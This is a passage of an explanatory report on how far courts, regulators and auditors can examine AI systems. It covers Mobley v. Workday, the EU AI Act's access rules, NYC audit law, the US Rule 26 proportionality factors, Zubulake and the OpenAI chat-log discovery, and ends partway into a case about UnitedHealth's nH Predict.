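# How deeply to examine an AI system when stakes and access to information are unequal

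## What an examiner of an AI system needs to see, and who holds it

Courts, regulators and auditors often need to find out how an artificial intelligence (AI) system behaves, even though another organisation built it and keeps the records. An examiner is anyone who investigates from outside in this way, and the examined company is the developer or user that has to answer. Some examiners can only send inputs to a system and read the outputs, while others read internal files, question engineers and inspect the model itself. Deeper scrutiny costs more, takes longer and exposes trade secrets and personal data, but shallow scrutiny can miss discrimination or danger.

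No common rule determines how deeply an examiner may investigate an AI system. United States federal courts use six proportionality factors to limit the exchange of evidence in civil cases. The European Union's AI Act classifies systems mainly by what people use them for. Other rules depend on the computing power used to train a model or on the developer's revenue, and the supervisors of banking, insurance, medicine and aviation have their own methods. The American factors don't bind any of these regulators, but they are useful for comparison because courts use them to weigh the importance of a dispute and the parties' unequal access to information against the cost of obtaining evidence.

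### A rejected applicant, a regulator and a software company

The lawsuit *Mobley v. Workday*, in a federal court in California, shows the difficulty. According to the trade publication HR Dive, Derek Mobley alleges that companies using screening tools from the software firm Workday rejected him for more than 100 positions. He claims that Workday's AI is more likely to reject applicants who are African American, disabled or over 40. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces job discrimination law, filed a brief supporting him, though it had never sued an employer over AI, according to Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). Workday also has an interest in the answer, and has said publicly that it tests its tools for bias.

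In May 2025 the court let the age claim go forward on behalf of applicants nationwide. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) noted that Mobley had to meet only a low standard for this. By then the two sides were arguing over discovery, the stage of an American civil case in which each side can compel the other to hand over relevant information. The requests appear in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2025), a 19 May order of the US District Court for the Northern District of California. Mobley wanted to know the demographic group of each person in the data that Workday had used to check its models for bias. Workday replied that no such data existed, and the judge accepted this. Mobley also asked for internal audit documents, records of applicants at several companies, and documents on how Workday developed its services. The judge did not immediately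 rule on any of these other requests.

A year later she ruled on the main ones. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, describes the rulings. She let Workday keep its bias-testing data secret because its lawyers had curated the data and used the results to give legal advice. Workday also did not have to produce its customers' applicant data, because it had no legal right to obtain that data on demand, even though some of those customers had told the plaintiffs to ask Workday. The plaintiffs did win access to Workday's own federal equal-employment records, because Workday recruits with the same tools it sells.

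More than 15,000 people have since joined the age claim, and in November 2026 Workday asked the court to break up the group. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI ever scored the overwhelming majority of them, and that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data from discovery contained no ages. These are one party's arguments, due for a hearing on 9 March 2027, but they complicate the usual picture of information asymmetry, in which one side holds most of the relevant information and the other can get it only by asking. Workday has the models, the code and the test results, while its customers control the applicants' records, and the ages on which the whole claim depends may not exist in usable form in either place.

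### Models, systems and the companies behind them

A model consists largely of numbers, called weights. During training, a computer adjusts them using example data until the model turns an input, such as a résumé, into a useful output, such as a score. An AI system is the model plus whatever puts it to use, including the interface, the filters and the cut-off below which a recruiter never sees a candidate. An examiner who tests only the model can therefore miss harm caused by how an employer set up the system. Workday says that each customer turns on and configures the disputed features itself.

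The EU AI Act assigns duties by role. A provider develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority in its professional activity. Under these definitions, Workday would be the provider and the employers would be deployers. Workday would also be a deployer when it uses the system to hire its own staff. American courts have no ready-made division of this kind, and part of Workday's defence is that it is a vendor and that employers made the decisions.

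A general-purpose AI model can perform a wide range of tasks and go into many products. Legislators often gauge such models by their training compute, the amount of arithmetic used to train them. It is usually measured as the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) in the training run, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. This total differs from the similar-looking figure for a chip's speed, which is the number of operations per second.

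### What an examiner can ask for

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists more than thirty kinds of material that an AI company can make available to an auditor. Most of these, plus source code, fit into eight groups.

| Material | What it is | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | The scores, text or decisions that the system returns for a given input | Anyone who can use the system; a job applicant may see only the rejection |
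| Documentation | Descriptions of the system's design, training, testing and known limits | The provider, which may pass part of it to deployers |
| Logs | Automatic records of what the running system did and when | The provider or the deployer, depending on who runs the software |
| Training data | The examples from which the model learned | The provider or its data suppliers |
| Source code | The instructions that programmers wrote to train the model and run the system around it | The provider |
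| Weights | The numbers inside the model that result from training | The provider, unless it has published them |
| Internal records | Minutes, e-mails, incident reports and risk assessments | Each company, for its own decisions |
| Staff | Engineers, managers and directors who can explain what happens in practice | Each company, for its own employees |

Auditors use a shorthand for combinations of these. Black-box access means inputs and outputs only. Grey-box access adds material such as logs or output probabilities, and white-box access opens the model's internals, including its weights. The depth of scrutiny also depends on time and computing power, which Brundage and colleagues count among the things an auditor needs from the company. An examiner with the weights and two days to study them may learn less than one with ordinary user access and three months.

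### Where the parties are unequal

Discovery and inspection powers most directly address unequal access to information. This inequality often comes with three others, and a remedy for one may have no effect on the rest.

An examiner also needs money and staff. Brundage and colleagues estimate, very loosely, that the lightest audit they propose for developers of the most advanced AI would cost $300,000 to $600,000, and the next level $1 million or more. A single job applicant cannot pay for an audit like that. Joining a group claim spreads the cost, which is one reason both sides care so much about whether Mobley's group may stay together.

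An examiner needs technical skill as well as access. New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use automated hiring tools to commission a yearly bias audit from an independent auditor and publish a summary. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the department reviewed 32 published audits and found one problem, while the state comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. Nobody had withheld those documents from the department. But according to the comptroller, it neither used its formal enforcement workbook nor consulted the city's technology office, so the failure was partly procedural, not only a lack of expertise.

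When a hiring system wrongly rejects an applicant, the applicant loses a job, while the vendor that controls the evidence pays much of the cost of an examination and may gain nothing from it. Brundage and colleagues argue more generally that people other than the developers live with the consequences of AI systems they can hardly scrutinise or contest.

In real disputes, a party can face one of these inequalities without the others. A bank suing its AI supplier may have as much money and as many lawyers as the supplier but know nothing about the training data. A regulator may have all the documents but no one who can interpret them. A court order for more documents would help the bank but do very little for the regulator.

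### Who examines, and by what authority

A lawsuit lets a litigant demand information from the other side, and a judge can enforce the demand. The litigant must first show that the material is relevant and proportionate to the case. Even then, privilege may protect it, as it protected Workday's bias tests, or it may be outside the other side's control. The litigant's right to look covers only that dispute and ends with it.

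Regulators get their authority from legislation and can act without an injured claimant. Under the AI Act, national market surveillance authorities, which police products on sale in the EU, supervise high-risk systems. These are systems whose use or product category makes them subject to the Act's fullest requirements. *Article 74*, in the European Commission's official online text as of 27 July 2026, entitles these authorities to full access to a provider's documentation and to its training, validation and testing data, where relevant and limited to what their tasks require.

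A hired auditor works under a contract with the company being examined. Brundage and colleagues observe that developers usually grant non-public access through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence the audit's timing and scope and what the auditor publishes. Legislation can create demand for such audits without solving this problem. Local Law 144 requires employers to hire an auditor, yet audit providers have told researchers that they struggled to get the data they needed. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) argues that an outside assessor may still have fewer conflicts of interest than a company reviewing itself, but warns that tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know remain notoriously hard to build.

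*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) matches examiners to the access they typically get. Trusted outside auditors have grey-box access, regulators have grey-box or white-box, and independent researchers and ordinary users have only black-box. Its scheme omits litigants, whose access depends on what a judge orders and can range from a few spreadsheets to the source code.

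### Why one depth does not fit every system

Local Law 144 is close to a natural experiment in examining every system to the same depth, since it prescribes much the same calculation for every hiring tool. The auditor calculates a selection rate for each sex and racial group, which is the share of applicants the tool advances (or, for tools that give scores, the share who score above the median). The auditor then divides each rate by that of the most selected group to get an impact ratio. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's ratio is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. This is right at the threshold of the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb under which a ratio below 0.8 suggests that a tool disadvantages a group.

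Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected 116 of these audits and found that 83% lacked the race or sex of some applicants. They also calculated how far the missing data could move the results. If a tool selected *s* of the *n* known applicants in a group, and *x* applicants have no recorded group, the group's true selection rate lies between *s* / (*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) / (*n* + *x*). The lower limit assumes that all *x* belonged to the group and were rejected, and the upper limit that all *x* belonged to it and were selected. If 50 more people in the example above had applied without giving their sex, the women's rate could be as low as 40/150 or as high as 90/150. Their impact ratio, measured against an unchanged rate for men, could be anything from 0.53 to 1.2. Under such extreme assumptions, 70% of the impact ratios they examined could fall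 below 0.8. Under the milder assumption that the unknown applicants resembled the known ones, the share was 28%.

The law also lets an auditor pool data from several employers, so an employer can publish an audit that contains little or no evidence about its own hiring. If there is too little real data, the auditor may use test data, which in at least one case consisted of scores from a random number generator. The required calculation leaves out age and disability, so an auditor could comply fully with the law without addressing the age claim in *Mobley*.

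Examining every system at the greatest depth would fail for other reasons. Bot Mutiny reports Workday's figure of more than 11,500 organisations using its software, each with its own settings. At $300,000 each, examining them all would cost about $3.45 billion. The $300,000 price is for audits of the most advanced AI developers, and a hiring tool should cost less to examine, but even a tenth of that total would be hard to justify for employers that never turned on the disputed features. Each examination would also give more people copies of applicants' personal data, and perhaps of the weights. The extra work could easily be misdirected too, since inspecting Workday's weights would not supply the missing ages.

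### Two meanings of proportionality

American and European lawyers mean different things when they say that scrutiny should be proportionate. In American discovery, proportionality is a balancing test under Rule 26(b)(1) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. The judge weighs six factors on the facts of each case, including the importance of the issues and the parties' relative access to information. A strong showing on one factor can make up for a weak one on another.

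In EU law, the general principle of proportionality limits what public authorities may do. A measure must be suitable for achieving a legitimate aim. It must also be necessary, meaning that no milder measure would achieve the aim as well, and its burden must not be excessive in relation to the aim. A measure that fails any one of these requirements is unlawful.

Article 74 applies the idea of necessity to source code by making access a last resort. An authority must make a reasoned request, must need the code to assess whether a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements, and must have exhausted tests and checks based on the provider's data and documentation or found them insufficient. An EU authority investigating a recruitment tool would therefore be entitled from the start to the kind of development records that Mobley's lawyers had to argue for, but to see the source code it would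 have to meet conditions that the text of Rule 26 does not contain.

Under either approach, someone has to judge what deeper access would reveal before anyone has looked. The examiner usually knows too little to judge this well, and the company, which could judge it best, often has good reason to keep access narrow. This leaves open how to decide the depth of the examination.

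## The six proportionality factors in United States civil discovery

Federal judges in the United States regularly decide how far one party may search another's files before anyone knows what the search will find. Under Rule 26(b)(1), a party can obtain material that is not privileged, is relevant to a claim or defence, and is "proportional to the needs of the case". The rule lists six factors for judging proportionality. Privileged material, such as Workday's bias tests, stays protected however strongly those factors favour a request. A committee of judges, lawyers and academics drafts the rules and publishes notes explaining them. EDRM's *Rule 26*, an online reference for lawyers who handle electronic evidence, reprints the rule with the committee's note on the 2015 revision.

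### What a judge weighs

The importance of the issues at stake comes first in the list because a lawsuit can matter for reasons other than money. The committee wrote in 1983, and repeated in 2015, that cases about employment practices or free speech may have importance "far beyond the monetary amount involved". A claim that hiring software screens out older applicants seems to be such a case.

The amount in controversy is what the parties stand to gain or lose financially. It is usually the sum that the plaintiff claims or could claim in good faith, according to the *Guidelines and Best Practices for Implementing the 2015 Discovery Amendments Concerning Proportionality* from Duke Law School's Bolch Judicial Institute. The rule's drafters deliberately listed it after the importance of the issues. *The Proportionality Principle after the 2015 Amendments* (Allman, 2020) quotes the subcommittee's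 chair, who feared that judges would impose inappropriate limits if money came first. A group claim raises the amount without changing the evidence. Records of how a hiring tool ranks people might cost too much to produce for one applicant's lawsuit but be well worth it for 15,000 applicants.

The parties' relative access to information became an explicit factor only in 2015. In Campbell, Koeltl and colleagues (2015), *The Nuts and Bolts of the 2015 Discovery Amendments*, a panel discussion among people involved in the reforms, Judge Derek Pullan traced the factor to Utah, whose state rules he had helped rewrite. Utah had limited discovery according to the amount in controversy, and its rule-makers saw that these limits would be unjust where one side had nearly all the information, as often happens when an employee sues over a dismissal. Employment lawyers told the federal committee of a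 related worry, that a company producing almost all the documents might cite that imbalance as proof that the employee's requests were disproportionate. Judge David Campbell, who chaired the committee, said that it added the factor to counter this argument. In its note, the committee accepted that the burden of responding often falls more heavily on the party with more information, "and properly so".

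A federal court in Massachusetts applied the new factor two weeks after it took effect, in *Doe v. Trustees of Boston College*. Allman reports that the court held that a party with superior access needs a "stronger showing of burden and expense" to avoid producing documents. This higher standard cannot help obtain information that neither side has, such as the missing ages in *Mobley*. Allman also found that judges gave the factor only limited attention in their early rulings.

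The parties' resources include staff and technology as well as money. The committee warned that considering them does not "justify unlimited discovery requests addressed to a wealthy party", nor does it excuse a poor party from answering. In *Salazar v. McDonald's* (2016), a federal court in California cited this passage and treated the ability to pay as essentially irrelevant. That seems to go further than the committee, which kept resources on the list. Judge John Koeltl, a former committee member, told the panel that a lack of resources may also change how access is given. For example, a party that cannot afford to collect its records might invite the other side to inspect them.

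The judge considers how much the requested material would help to resolve the issues, because a party can ask for unimportant evidence even in an important lawsuit. In *Pertile v. GM* (2016), a vehicle rollover case, the plaintiffs wanted GM's complex modelling software. The Colorado court accepted that the software was relevant but did not make GM produce it, because the plaintiffs had not shown that other discovery was inadequate. The ruling resembles the AI Act's last-resort rule for source code, although Rule 26 did not require the judge to treat software that way.

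The remaining factor is whether the burden or expense of the discovery outweighs its likely benefit. This is close to a definition of proportionality, and Chilton Varner, a trial lawyer on the panel, described the other five factors as a road map for reaching it. The Bolch Judicial Institute's guidelines set no ratio of burden to benefit, and the burden is not purely financial. In *Duvall v. BopCo* (2016), a Louisiana court rejected a testing protocol because the amount at stake did not justify its risks and burdens.

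Information is unequal here too, because the company that holds the evidence also knows what retrieving it would cost. The committee acknowledged that a party claiming undue burden usually has far better information about that burden, "perhaps the only information". It therefore expects the company to support its claim about the cost and the requester to explain how the material bears on the case. The judge considers both accounts when deciding, but still depends on the company's own estimate unless someone tests it.

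None of the factors has a fixed weight, and Campbell said that judges need not discuss all six in every case. The Washington Legal Foundation (2018), a pro-business legal group, singled out *Oxbow Carbon v. Union Pacific*, a multimillion-dollar dispute in which the court did consider all six and ordered additional discovery. The defendants had requested it, so the factors can also work against the plaintiff.

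### Four revisions in thirty-two years

In 1983 the committee responded to what it called "over-discovery" by requiring judges to limit requests that were unduly burdensome or expensive, given the needs of the case, the amount in controversy, the limits on the parties' resources and the importance of the issues. Under a companion provision, anyone who signed a request, response or objection certified that it was within similar limits. The committee remarked that judges had mostly been reluctant to intervene.

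The 1993 revision added two factors: how the burden of the discovery compares with its benefit, and how important the discovery is in resolving the issues. It also moved all the limits into a separate paragraph for ease of reference. The committee later conceded that this may have weakened them, because lawyers could now read them as separate from the definition of what was discoverable. By 2000 the committee had heard repeatedly that courts were not using the limits as intended, so it added a sentence referring back to them, which it called "otherwise redundant".

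The 2015 revision grew out of a 2010 conference at Duke, where about 200 lawyers, judges and professors discussed how well the rules worked. The drafters put the factors back into the definition of scope and added relative access as a factor. They also removed a sentence that lawyers had used to demand anything "reasonably calculated" to lead to admissible evidence. Koeltl told the panel that in 1946 this sentence was meant only to stop people from refusing to answer a question because the answer would be inadmissible at trial. The revision also ended judges' rarely used power to allow discovery on the wider subject of a lawsuit for good cause.

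The 2015 move was significant on paper. Relevant material had been discoverable unless a judge limited it, but disproportionate material is now outside the scope of discovery from the start. The committee nevertheless insisted that it had not changed anyone's responsibilities.

### From the first meeting to a ruling

Much of discovery takes place without a judge. The two sides first confer and draw up a plan, which covers how to preserve electronic records and in what form to produce them. In most cases, each side must make its initial disclosure within 14 days of that conference, naming the people and supplying or describing the documents it may use to support its case.

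This duty does not cover evidence that would only help the opponent. A company does not have to disclose an unflattering internal audit unless the other side requests it, and the other side has to know enough to make that request. The committee noted that a party may need detailed information about another party's computer systems just to frame an intelligent request, and that the requesting party can seek this information too if it is relevant and proportional.

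A company that objects to a discovery request has to say why. The committee ruled out "boilerplate" objections, and in *Carr v. State Farm* (2015) a federal court in Texas required the party resisting discovery to provide specific information. The court also warned that the requester may have to make its own showing on many or all of the factors (K&L Gates, *Court Applies Amended Rule 26*, 2015).

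If the two sides try in good faith to settle the dispute and fail, the requester can ask the judge to compel production. In a common sequence, followed by the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire, the requester first shows that the material is relevant, and the objector then shows that the request is improper. But in *Gilead v. Merck* (2016), a California court told the requester to show proportionality "before anything else", and Utah's state courts always put this burden on the requester. Pullan thinks the difference mainly determines which side speaks first. That could still matter a good deal to a party that has to explain the value of documents it has never seen.

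The judge may order part of what the requester wants and postpone the rest. The Bolch Judicial Institute's guidelines recommend starting with the subjects and sources that are most clearly proportional, then using the results to decide about further discovery. For good cause, the judge can also issue a protective order that shields a party from undue burden or embarrassment, sets the time and place of disclosure, or divides the cost.

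The party that produces the documents normally pays for the work. Although the 2015 text mentions cost allocation, the committee wrote that it should not become a common practice, and Campbell said it should be rare. Koeltl gave the panel a plausible example, in which a wealthy requester insists on information the judge does not consider critical.

### Five backup tapes in *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*

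Laura Zubulake, an equities trader who earned about $650,000 a year, sued the bank UBS for sex discrimination and retaliation. UBS gave her about 100 pages of e-mails. She already had some 450 pages of her own, including messages that UBS should have produced but hadn't. Many deleted messages survived only on backup tapes, each of which took about five days to restore. UBS estimated that restoring the tapes would cost $175,000, excluding its lawyers' time, and wanted Zubulake to pay.

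In *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg LLC*, Judge Shira Scheindlin (2003) first separated accessible from inaccessible data. UBS had to produce anything it could readily search, including e-mails on optical disks, at its own expense. She would consider making Zubulake share the cost only for the inaccessible data, which was on backup tapes. Earlier courts had shifted costs to plaintiffs who could not show that the records were likely to be a "gold mine", but Scheindlin noted that plaintiffs can rarely show this before they have seen the records. So she ordered UBS to restore five tapes of Zubulake's choice and report the results, the time and the money spent. She borrowed this approach from *McPeek v. Ashcroft*, in which another judge had ordered a similar test.

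Zubulake chose the tapes with her supervisor's e-mails from May to September 2001, a period that included her formal discrimination complaint and ended just before her dismissal. According to Scheindlin's second 2003 opinion in *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg LLC*, a contractor recovered 8,344 e-mails from them. A search for her name and initials found 1,541, and UBS accepted that about 600 of these fell within her request.

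Zubulake's lawyers presented 68 of the e-mails as highly relevant. In one, the supervisor suggested to a colleague how to word a complaint against her, though he had testified that he did not solicit the complaint. The judge agreed that the e-mails were relevant and revealed a hostile relationship, but none directly showed that the supervisor disliked Zubulake because she was a woman.

The five tapes also provided a measured price, which UBS projected onto the 72 that remained.

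| Work | Five sample tapes | Remaining 72 tapes (projected) | Who pays for the remaining tapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restoring and searching | $11,524.63 | $165,954.67 | UBS 75%, Zubulake 25% |
| Lawyers' and paralegals' review | $7,478.80 | $107,694.72 | UBS |
| Total | $19,003.43 | $273,649.39 | |

Scheindlin divided the cost using seven factors, which she adapted from an earlier court's list and the version of the rule then in force. She gave the most weight to how well Zubulake had targeted her request and whether the information was available elsewhere. Both factors weighed against making Zubulake pay, though the second did so only slightly.

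The amount in controversy was harder to establish. Zubulake's side estimated her potential damages at between $15.3 million and $19.2 million, while UBS put them at no more than $1.265 million. Restoring the tapes would cost about 1% of her estimates but 13% of UBS's. Scheindlin could not tell which side was right, so she assumed the case was worth several million dollars and concluded that the cost was not significantly disproportionate. UBS's far greater resources also weighed against shifting the cost, although Scheindlin thought Zubulake might be able to afford part of it.

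The importance of the issues made no difference. Scheindlin called workplace discrimination important but common, and found nothing especially novel in this lawsuit. If other judges reason this way, the importance factor will do little to help an ordinary claim of biased hiring. Such reasoning is hard to reconcile with the committee's decision to single out employment practices.

Scheindlin charged Zubulake a quarter of the restoration and search costs, or about $41,500. Most of the considerations favoured Zubulake, so her share was less than half, but she still had to pay something because the value of the remaining tapes was speculative. UBS had to pay the whole cost of review because it alone decided how much to spend on it, and it had chosen a lawyer at $410 an hour. Zubulake would therefore pay about 15% of the projected total. Scheindlin described the exact division as "a matter of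 judgment and fairness", and another judge might well have chosen 10% or 40% instead of 25%.

The sample was better evidence of the cost of restoring the other tapes than of their contents. Restoring one tape is much like restoring another, but Zubulake had picked the months most likely to contain incriminating messages. Scheindlin nevertheless presumed that the 68 e-mails were reasonably representative of all 77 tapes. A few tapes chosen at random would have been a fairer sample. During the restoration, according to K&L Gates' *Zubulake IV*, the parties discovered that some tapes were missing, and Zubulake returned to court to ask that UBS pay the full cost of restoring the others.

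### Did the 2015 amendment favour defendants?

The committee approved the 2015 changes unanimously, according to its report to the U.S. Courts, but lawyers were far more divided. *Application of the New "Proportionality" Discovery Rule in Class Actions* (Klonoff, 2018) counts 2,345 written comments on the proposals, compared with 91 on a later set of amendments. Plaintiffs' lawyers and most of the academics who commented feared that companies would use proportionality to withhold the evidence needed to prove a case. Defence lawyers expected lighter obligations and were delighted. *The Anti-Plaintiff Pending Amendments to the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure* (Moore, 2015) states the critics' charge in its title. Chief Justice John Roberts also called the amendments a big deal, but said they would not prevent legitimate discovery.

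Klonoff then read every published ruling on a motion to compel discovery in a proposed class action from December 2015 to April 2018, about 135 in all. He concluded that the outcome in virtually every case would almost certainly have been the same under the old text. In about 15% of the rulings, the defendant wanted evidence from the plaintiffs, a situation that neither camp had considered.

Klonoff had served on the committee that wrote the amendment, which might incline him to think it harmless. But he acknowledges that his count of published rulings would miss any plaintiffs who decided not to sue, asked for less or gave way in negotiations.

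*Mountain or Molehill?* (Baicker-McKee, 2017) reported a "staggering change" in how often courts and parties used proportionality to narrow or eliminate requests. Allman notes that a year earlier, Baicker-McKee and David Herr could not find a single case in which they could confidently say that the amendment had caused a court to refuse discovery. These findings are compatible because judges may cite proportionality more often when they reject requests that they would previously have rejected as too burdensome.

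The best evidence of what happened outside published rulings comes from lawyers. The Bolch Judicial Institute's *National Survey of Counsel Concerning 2015 Discovery Amendments to the Federal Rules* (2019) collected 503 responses from members of seven legal organisations. Of those who answered a question about the new emphasis on the proportionality factors, 52% had seen no change in costs. Among lawyers who usually represent plaintiffs, 54% considered the effect of this emphasis unfair or very unfair, compared with 4% of those who usually represent defendants.

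The committee had said that it was not changing who had to prove proportionality. But 53% of the plaintiffs' lawyers reported that courts always or usually made the requester show it first, compared with 21% of the defence lawyers. The respondents chose to take part, and people on opposite sides may remember the same hearings differently. Still, the survey is a reason not to rely only on the rulings Klonoff reviewed. Those rulings are good evidence that judges did not suddenly close off discovery, but much weaker evidence that plaintiffs lost nothing in the negotiations that come before a ruling.

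### Examinations without a judge

Judge Scheindlin could order a test run, require an account of the cost and decide who paid for the rest. Most AI audits have no one with these powers. An auditor who doubts a company's estimate can propose a test run, but the company may refuse, and their contract determines the price.

The factors also depend on a lawsuit with defined issues. An auditor searching for faults that nobody has yet noticed cannot say which dispute the evidence would resolve. There may be no amount in controversy either, and where there is one, it measures what the parties could win or lose, not the harm to people outside the case. The factors also have no fixed weights. A judge can weigh them after hearing two opponents argue about one request, but a regulator responsible for thousands of systems needs a way to decide in advance which to examine closely.

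Courts give American agencies more room to investigate than they give litigants. The leading case is *United States v. Morton Salt Co.*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 1950. The Federal Trade Commission had ordered companies to stop certain practices and later demanded further reports on how they were complying. The companies argued that the commission had no power to demand those reports.

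The Court upheld the demand. It compared the Commission to a grand jury, which can investigate on suspicion or to assure itself that nobody is breaking the law. It reasoned that the Commission was only seeking answers from the people who were best able to give them and had the most reason to withhold them. Such a demand is valid if the inquiry is within the agency's authority, the demand is not too indefinite and the information is reasonably relevant, and even "official curiosity" could be a sufficient reason for making it.

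Under this test, an agency does not have to prove that the benefit of each document exceeds the cost of producing it, so it could obtain records that a judge would refuse to a private plaintiff. The Court still required that the disclosure not be unreasonable, and said that a demand can be so sweeping and so unrelated to the matter under investigation that it exceeds the agency's power. A company that finds a demand excessive should first ask the agency to narrow it, which neither company in *Morton Salt* had done. One of them had warned that the Commission might next require carmakers to file automobiles with their reports. The Court declined to define the limits in the abstract, but said that they would stop the Commission well short of that.

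## How courts have applied the factors to AI systems

An American agency can demand answers out of "official curiosity", but a private litigant has to win access to an AI system one request at a time. Few rulings address how deep that access should go, and most come from magistrate judges, who manage the early stages of a case for a district judge. Each ruling depends heavily on the claims in its own lawsuit, and none binds a judge in another case. The largest of these disputes is about users' prompts to ChatGPT and its responses.

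### Twenty million ChatGPT conversations

The New York Times, other newspapers and some authors accuse OpenAI of infringing their copyright by training ChatGPT on their work. A federal court in New York is handling 16 such lawsuits together, according to the National Law Review's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026). OpenAI's main defence is fair use, which permits some unlicensed copying, depending partly on whether the copying harms the market for the original.

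In May 2024 the newspapers asked for the chat logs related to their content. In a later court filing, OpenAI (2025) explained that it compresses old conversations and can then search only a few details, such as the date, so it would have to decompress billions of them to find every mention of the Times. The two sides therefore agreed to use a sample but disagreed on its size. The newspapers proposed more than 1.4 billion conversations, and OpenAI offered 20 million. The newspapers then asked the court for 120 million before settling for 20 million. OpenAI had preserved tens of billions of logs, so the sample was about 0.1 per cent or less.

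The sample size mattered because the newspapers were looking for rare conversations. They estimated that only 0.001% to 0.006% of conversations had any specific connection to their claims, or 200 to 1,200 in a sample of 20 million. Cochran's formula, a standard tool for planning samples that OpenAI had itself relied on, gives the necessary size as *n* = *z*²*p*(1 − *p*)/*e*², where *p* is the share to be estimated, *e* is the acceptable margin of error, and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. If the true share were 0.001%, a random sample of 100,000 would contain roughly one such conversation. A sample of 20 million would measure the share to within about 14% of its value, and one of 120 million to within about 6%.

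In October 2025 the newspapers demanded the whole sample, and OpenAI offered to search it instead. OpenAI would hand over the conversations it found using keywords and n-gram matching, which looks for runs of consecutive words that also appear in an article. For the rest, it would use classifiers (programs that sort conversations by type) to show how people used ChatGPT without anyone having to read what they wrote.

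Magistrate Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million ChatGPT logs in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025). She did not decide whether OpenAI had already agreed to this, which the parties "vehemently dispute". She wrote that OpenAI had failed to explain why its removal of identifying details and the existing protective order, which restricts how the parties use evidence, were not enough to protect users. She also cited *Concord Music Group v. Anthropic*, in which a California judge had ordered Anthropic to produce an entire sample of five million records. OpenAI replied that Anthropic had volunteered that sample, so the California judge had never weighed users' privacy against a forced disclosure.

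Wang refused to reconsider in December. According to OpenAI's filing, she found that conversations reproducing the newspapers' work were relevant to their claims, and that the other conversations were relevant to OpenAI's defence because they showed what else people did with ChatGPT. She considered the burden on OpenAI and its users minimal.

OpenAI then objected to the district judge, Sidney Stein. It pointed out that its software removed names, contact details and numeric identifiers but was not designed to remove private facts, such as a user's finances or immigration status. Even a record without a name can identify someone. After AOL published search queries from 650,000 anonymised users in 2006, two Times reporters identified one of them. OpenAI also complained that Wang had refused to make the Times hand over its staff's chat logs, which contained the same kind of private information.

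Stein upheld the orders on 5 January 2026. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) lists the three safeguards he relied on: the reduction from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, the removal of identifying details, and the protective order. The reduction protects people outside the sample but, as OpenAI had argued, not those in it, whose privacy depends on the other two safeguards. Stein was reviewing Wang's decision only for clear error or a mistake of law, so he did not have to find that her solution was the best one.

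OpenAI relied mainly on *SEC v. Rajaratnam*, in which an appeals court blocked the disclosure of thousands of wiretapped conversations that no one had yet sorted for relevance. Stein distinguished the two cases because investigators had recorded those calls secretly and perhaps illegally, whereas ChatGPT's users had voluntarily given their words to OpenAI.

Stein rejected OpenAI's search proposal partly because conversations unrelated to the newspapers' work could still bear on fair use. He also found no authority requiring a judge to choose the least burdensome method or explain why she rejected an alternative. OpenAI had cited a provision of Rule 26 that limits discovery when a less burdensome route exists, but that provision refers to getting the material from "some other source", and OpenAI proposed filtering the same source. Data Privacy and Security Insider also suggests, without attributing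 the point to Stein, that if one side designs and runs the search, the other may be unable to check what the search missed.

In January 2026, Wang largely rejected requests to expand discovery (Law360, *Authors Guild et al v. OpenAI Inc. et al*), but on 9 March she ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs. They date from before OpenAI added a filter to stop ChatGPT from repeating protected text (Bloomberg Law, *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit*, 2026). *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) described these logs as "recently discovered" and noted that the parties had yet to discuss how to protect users' privacy. Wang's short order left her reasons for a later opinion. The two productions total 108 million conversations, close to the 120 million the newspapers had once wanted, though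 the older logs are mainly useful for showing what ChatGPT did before the filter.

In July the newspapers asked the court to punish OpenAI for allegedly deleting logs and concealing for two years that it had tools to search for their content (Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*). They say an OpenAI employee's testimony contradicts what the company had told the court (ABC News' *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*, 2026). OpenAI called the allegations "blatantly false" (World IP Review's *NYT accuses OpenAI of lying and destroying evidence*). If the allegations are true, the parties negotiated the sample based on a misleading account of what OpenAI could search. The rule's drafters had acknowledged that companies have this advantage.

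In early November 2026, the case involving the logs was still undecided, and publishers asserting rights in 10.8 million works were waiting for a ruling on whether the court could resolve it without a trial, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026).

### The documents behind nH Predict

Chat logs can show how a system behaves but not how a company's employees use it. The employees' use was at issue in *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc.* (2026), from the US District Court for the District of Minnesota. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth and its subsidiary naviHealth used a program called nH Predict to deny coverage for post-acute care, which patients need after leaving hospital. According to their insurance documents, clinical staff and physicians would make these decisions. An earlier ruling left only the claims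 about whether UnitedHealth broke that promise.

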